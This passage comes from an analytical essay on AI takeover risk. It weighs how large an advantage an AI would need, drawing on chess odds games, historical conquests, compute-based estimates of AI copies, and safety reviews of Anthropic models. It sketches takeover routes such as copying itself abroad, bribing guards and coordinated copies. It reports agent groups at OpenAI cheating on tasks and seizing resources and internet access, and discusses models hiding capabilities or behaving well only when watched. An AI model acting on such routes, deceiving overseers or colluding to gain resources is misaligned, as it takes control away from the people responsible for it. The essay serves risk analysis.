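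Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organizations hand over authority gradually. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner told it to fetch some "as quickly as possible" would never get a more important job. This is a good reason to expect that careless or unreliable systems won't get much power. It is less reason to expect the same of a capable system, since one that does every small job well is likely to be given bigger ones. The small jobs also wouldn't reveal whether it behaved well only because somebody was checking. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

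Limits remain even when people willingly give an AI system resources. A company that gives an agent a budget can cap its spending, and can cancel the arrangement if the results are bad. What the system can do then depends on how much it has received and how quickly its owners would notice a problem.

### What people can change

Most social limits that slow AI today are rules and habits, which people can change. A legislature can shorten the approval process for a power plant, a hospital can let a program order tests, and a software company can stop requiring a person to read every change. Competition gives them a reason to do so. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish cites *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress in which the United States and China set up special economic zones without some of the usual obstacles. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may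 be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI a technology like any other.

An AI system may not be able to remove a limit even if people can. Somebody with the authority has to agree, and others may resist, as many have resisted self-driving cars. Some changes also take years after everyone has agreed to them. Factory owners who wanted electric production lines, for example, still had to put up new buildings and train their workers.

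A few limits don't depend on anyone's permission. A day has 24 hours, so people who spend more attention on one thing have less for everything else. Only one candidate can win an election, and two companies can't both own the same piece of land. Greater intelligence might help one side win, but no amount of it would let both win. People also know things about their own plans and wishes that others can learn only from what they say or do.

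Even these limits can matter less once people delegate tasks to AI systems. Someone who lets an AI assistant read their mail and choose their software no longer has to pay attention to either, so a seller has to influence the assistant's choice instead of theirs. These arrangements can also be hard to undo. For example, a hospital that has dismissed its schedulers can't easily switch off the program that replaced them.

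## How large an advantage is enough to prevail

The limits described so far mean that no AI system could be all-powerful, but a system trying to take control would only have to beat the people and machines that opposed it. Both sides in a war face the same two-week limit on weather forecasts, for example, and one side can still win.

A limit on what an AI system could do in a conflict, however intelligent it is, would stop it from prevailing only if that limit is below the level of capability needed to overcome all its opponents. Critics who point to chaos or to NP-hard problems have good evidence that a limit exists, but to rule out a takeover they would also need to show that it is below this level. People who fear a takeover rarely estimate the level, which leaves a gap in their argument too. It depends on what each side starts with as well as on how well each side thinks.

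### A small edge, many times over

Yudkowsky and Soares argue, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, that being strongly superior to people in only one or two respects may give an AI a decisive advantage, because even small advantages can compound very quickly. A gambling game shows when that works. Two players have 1,000 coins between them and bet one coin per round until one of them has everything. A player who starts with a coins and wins each round with probability p ends up with all of them with probability

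P = (1 − rᵃ) / (1 − r¹⁰⁰⁰), where r = (1 − p)/p

or simply a/1000 if p is exactly one half.

| Coins at the start | Wins 50% of rounds | Wins 51% of rounds | Wins 55% of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4% | 18% |
| 10 | 1% | 33% | 87% |
| 100 | 10% | 98% | Almost 100% |

A player who starts with a tenth of the coins and a tiny edge will almost certainly win the rest. A player with the same edge who starts with a single coin goes broke about 96% of the time, usually within the first few rounds. An AI system with a stolen credit card is closer to the player with one coin, while one that already runs a country's supply chains is closer to the player with a tenth of the coins.

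The game also assumes that the richer player keeps betting one coin at a time, no matter how many bets they lose in a row. People who noticed an AI system gaining on them could stop playing, for example by switching it off, if they were still able to.

### Small armies that won

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Spanish conquistadors as an example. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, made the case at length in a 2020 essay on Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532.

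The Spanish owed much of their success against the Aztecs and Incas to disease and local allies. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its population, including the new emperor. An epidemic had probably also killed the father of the Inca ruler Atahualpa, and the civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother was only just ending when Pizarro arrived. In the final siege of the Aztec capital, tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought alongside fewer than a thousand Spaniards. The Aztecs had already driven Cortés out once, killing hundreds of his men, and he recovered because Tlaxcala took him in.

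Kokotajlo uses Afonso's conquests to answer the objection that European conquests depended on disease. Afonso seized Goa and Malacca, where people had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. But these were ports within range of his ships' guns, and he didn't conquer the territory inland.

Cortés's allies are harder to count as evidence for only one side of the argument. He needed political skill to win them over, and an AI system might likewise recruit people with grievances. But the Tlaxcalans had an army and a reason to fight before he landed, so recruiting them also depended on conditions he hadn't created.

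The famous conquests also make success look more likely than it was. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida with much the same equipment as Cortés, and four of them eventually reached Mexico alive. The conquistadors' advantages were steel, horses, ships and experience of earlier conquests, not greater intelligence. Their success is evidence that a small group with a moderate advantage in power can sometimes defeat a much larger one, but it doesn't show how an AI system would turn intelligence into that power.

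### Chimpanzees, a cat and some emus

Humans do differ from chimpanzees in intelligence, which makes them a more relevant example. But as some of Bostrom's readers pointed out, accumulated culture may explain more of human dominance than individual brains do. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and to two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children were no better at reasoning about space, quantities and causes, but they were much better at learning by watching others.

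The anthropologist Joseph Henrich cites stranded explorers as further evidence. All 129 men of John Franklin's last Arctic expedition died after their ships got stuck in the ice in 1846, in a region where Inuit families had lived for generations. Franklin's men were presumably as intelligent as the Inuit, but they didn't know how to hunt seals through the ice.

If humans' advantage over chimpanzees comes from culture, a single brilliant machine is less frightening than that comparison suggests, but a large group of machines that share what they learn is more frightening. An AI system starts with much of what people have written down, and a developer can copy a trained system and its skills in far less time than it takes to teach a child.

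Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, made fun of the whole argument in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He suggested that if Einstein tried to put an unwilling cat into a carrier, the cat would win. His other example was Australia's 1932 war on emus, in which soldiers with machine guns tried to stop the birds from eating the wheat in Western Australia. The emus scattered whenever the shooting started, and the army gave up. Its commander claimed 986 kills for 9,860 rounds.

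Einstein might fail at first to get an unwilling cat into a carrier, which illustrates the difference between intelligence and control. But he could then put food in the carrier, use a towel, or ask a vet for a sedative. He is also trying not to hurt the cat, which rules out most of the ways a person could win. Even if the cat stays out of the carrier, Einstein decides where it lives and whether it can have kittens.

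The emus also lost in the end. The state offered a bounty, and hunters claimed it for 57,034 birds in six months of 1934. Farmers also put up fences. Separate kinds of emu on King Island and Kangaroo Island had already died out by the 1830s, without any plan to exterminate them, after Europeans arrived to hunt seals and ate the birds.

Cegłowski's examples do show that a much more intelligent side can fail badly at its first attempt. Such a failure hardly matters against emus, but people would investigate what happened and prepare for the next attack.

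### Chess without a rook

Chess players can measure how much greater skill is worth by playing games at odds, in which the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. The open-source project Leela Chess Zero runs programs that play people this way. Ordinary chess programs play poorly at odds because they choose moves as if the opponent will always find the best reply, and against perfect replies every move loses.

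The project therefore trained a special network for such positions, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). It also uses a setting suited to fallible opponents. According to the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, creating tension matters much more in these games than playing the best moves, even if that means giving up a few more pawns. He reports that in one month the program scored 57 out of 61 points in rapid games that it started without a knight.

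Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a stricter test, with prize money and players gathered in one club. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while the program moved at blitz speed on a home computer and played up to 12 games at once. Starting without a rook, it won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. It therefore scored 71% of the points, which corresponds to a performance rating of about 2321. A player needs a rating of 2300 to become a FIDE Master, the title two steps below grandmaster. In all five of the program's losses, its opponent played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by another chess program.

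People do far worse with less time. In games of three minutes plus two seconds per move, the rook-odds program won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50, a performance rating of 2909. By these figures, the program's rating is about 600 points lower when people have more time to think.

In a larger handicap, the program starts without its queen and the opponent without a knight. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the programs, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 blitz games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters tried and failed, even after Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, won the prize, by 20 points to 14 after trailing at the end of his first day.

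These results give a rough estimate of how much missing material better play can make up for. The Jerusalem report values a knight at about 3 pawns, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8, so a full set of pieces is worth about 37 pawns. The next table shows each handicap as a share of that total, and the rating of a person who would score 50% against the program at that handicap.

| Missing piece | Share of the army | Rating needed in slow games | Rating needed in blitz |
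|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 8% | About 2600 (strong grandmaster) | Over 2900 |
| Rook | 11% | About 2400 (International Master) | About 2900 |
| Queen | 22% | Perhaps 1800 (good club player) | Nearly 2400 |

The figure of 1800 is the least certain. It comes from subtracting the same 600 points from the blitz figure, and nobody has tested it in a match like the one in Jerusalem. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* also reports its author's suspicion, from playing the program, that online results are too favorable to it.

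Computer rating lists put the best chess programs above 3500, so a strong grandmaster has practically no chance against them in an equal game. But when the grandmaster has time to think, the program can overcome a handicap of only about a twelfth of its starting material. Without its queen, it would almost certainly lose a slow match to any grandmaster. In a blitz game, it can overcome a handicap two or three times as large as in a slow game.

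The program wins games in which its opponent has an extra rook, although a perfect player with that advantage would never lose. The five people who won in Jerusalem came close to perfect play by simplifying the position until little could go wrong. How much an intelligent system can achieve in a contest therefore depends on how many mistakes its opponents make, and a limit calculated for perfect opponents may be far too low for real ones.

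### What chess leaves out

Both sides in chess start with equal forces unless one plays with a handicap, and even a program that starts without its queen has more than three quarters of its material. An AI system running on a company's computers would start with no resources of its own, while its opponents would control the electricity supply, the police and the buildings that house its computers. That is a much greater handicap than any in the table. Unlike chess opponents, though, people voluntarily give resources to systems they find useful.

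Both players in a chess game also see the whole board and know that they are playing. In a real conflict, an AI system wouldn't know who had noticed it, and it couldn't find out by thinking harder. People wouldn't know what it was planning, and most might not know there was a conflict.

A conflict between people and an AI system would also have fewer rules than chess. Chess players can't win by unplugging their opponent, but people could unplug an AI system, at least while it runs on computers they control. The system could also do things that have no equivalent in chess, such as bribing a guard or copying itself to another country. It's hard to say which side would gain more from this freedom.

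Practice matters too. By December 2025, Leela's odds programs had played more than a million games against people and other opponents, and they could lose a game and simply start another. An AI system could rehearse parts of a takeover, such as hacking or persuasion, but it could not rehearse the whole plan in the real world, and it might not get another chance if an attempt failed.

### Many copies of an ordinary mind

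The argument for worrying about AI doesn't require a system to be as good at achieving goals in the world as the chess engine Leela is at chess. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that even AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and have more resources, and could win if they coordinated against us.

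His example draws on a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that uses the brain to estimate how much computing human-level AI would need. Such a system arrives around 2036. Its developer then uses as much computing as the training took to run several hundred million copies for a year. If training takes C operations and one copy needs f operations per second, the number of copies is

N = C / (f × 3.15 × 10⁷)

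because a year has about 31.5 million seconds. With C = 10³⁰ and f = 10¹⁴, N is about 320 million, which fits Karnofsky's figure.

Current training runs are much smaller. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The same amount of computing would run about 160,000 copies for a year, or only 1,600 if a human-level mind needs 10¹⁶ operations per second, Cannell's higher figure for the brain. So if human-level AI takes little computing to train, the computing used to train it would run far fewer copies than in Karnofsky's example.

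But a developer could use many more chips than it needed for training. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that all the world's AI chips together matched more than 15 million H100s. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per H100, that is enough to run between 1.5 million and 150 million copies at human speed, depending on which figure for the brain is right. The actual number would be lower, because chips reach only part of their maximum speed in practice. Each copy could work around the clock, about four times the hours of a full-time employee.

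Human-level AI systems wouldn't outnumber the world's 3.7 billion or so workers today, even if they ran on every AI chip on Earth. But Epoch AI found that AI chip capacity was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the chips could run as many human-level systems as there are workers by some point between late 2028 and mid-2032. Limits on power or chip production may well slow this growth before then.

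However, comparing effort within a single field may be more useful than comparing totals. About 5.5 million people work in computer security, according to the professional body ISC2. If 1.5 million expert copies worked on hacking around the clock, they would put in more hours than all of those people combined.

Karnofsky also assumes that the copies would coordinate. Copies might find this easier than people do, since they have the same training and perhaps the same goals. They would also share weaknesses, so a trick that exposed one copy might expose the others.

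Some evidence from 2026 suggests that groups of agents can work together against their developer's wishes. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how groups of AI agents at OpenAI coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. Some pressured each other and chose leaders. These groups didn't last, but new ones kept forming. Despite their coordination, they were nowhere near being able to overpower anyone.

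### Defenders with AI of their own

All these comparisons are between AI systems and people without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people will have AI too, and Cotra makes a similar point in *Could a company overpower nations*. Police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Similarly, AI now finds so many flaws in important software that developers need AI to repair them in time. If each side's AI is about equally good, the outcome depends again on resources, and people currently have nearly all of them.

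The first of two conditions for this defense is that the defenders' AI systems are on their side. If a company guards its computers with copies of the model it is worried about, and that model has goals of its own, the copies may have the same goals. A simpler, less capable system from another developer might be a more useful guard.

The second condition is that nobody gets too far ahead. Cotra thinks the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power, and a company may use its best model internally for months before outsiders have anything comparable. The same lead in time gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. If one developer is six months ahead and everyone's progress doubles in speed, those six months contain what used to be a year of improvement. The defenders would still have their initial advantage, like the extra rook in chess, but would face a stronger opponent.

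Two sides with equally capable AI can also be unevenly matched. An attacker can pick the weakest of a thousand hospitals, while the defenders have to protect all of them. But defenders can test their own systems in advance and fix the flaws they find, and they don't have to hide. For software, which side has the advantage probably depends on how quickly people install the fixes, one of the slow human steps that AI hasn't removed.

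### When safety depends on limited ability

Testing can partly show how far current systems are from being able to prevail. Anthropic's models are the best documented. In February 2026 the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developers didn't intend, as very low. By August its rating had risen to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

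METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the August assessment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with it. Their best guess in October was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged Anthropic's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

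The reason matters as much as the rating. Roughly,

risk = (chance that a system tries) × (chance that it succeeds if it tries)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of trying and a one in a thousand chance of succeeding if it tries. The risk is then one in ten thousand. If a later model is just as likely to try but would succeed one time in ten, the risk is one in a hundred, even though the goals are the same. A low risk rating that depends on limited ability therefore has to be justified again for every model, while one that depends on good goals or strong safeguards could still hold as ability increases.

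The second chance may also rise suddenly. In chess, a player rated D points below the opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A player rated 800 points below an opponent scores 1%, one rated 400 below scores 9%, and one rated 400 above scores 91%. The first 400 points of improvement therefore add 8 percentage points to the score, and the next 800 add 82. The results of Leela's odds programs followed a roughly similar pattern. According to Leela Chess Zero, probably nobody on the project imagined when it began in late 2023 that it would beat grandmasters by wide margins after starting without a rook. Two years later it was doing so in fast games. Nobody knows whether success at taking control would follow a similar curve, but it easily could if the contest had one decisive step.

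A lack of major incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In its March review of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) called the risk very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6. But a model may cause no incidents either because it isn't disposed to cause harm or because it can't yet do so, and a model of the second kind would start causing them as it improved.

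Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they conceal. The report acknowledges that this could be wrong, that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Each of these possibilities directly threatens safety if safety depends on the models' limited ability.

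Ability is also growing faster. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI itself.

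At twice the old speed, a two-year gap closes in one year, so developers have half as long to build safeguards that don't depend on the model being weak. Nobody knows how wide the gap is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it's hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, and she wants companies to publish far more of what they know. Anthropic let METR see much of what it knows, but according to Brinsa it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders mostly have to rely on METR's judgment of how fast the gap is closing.
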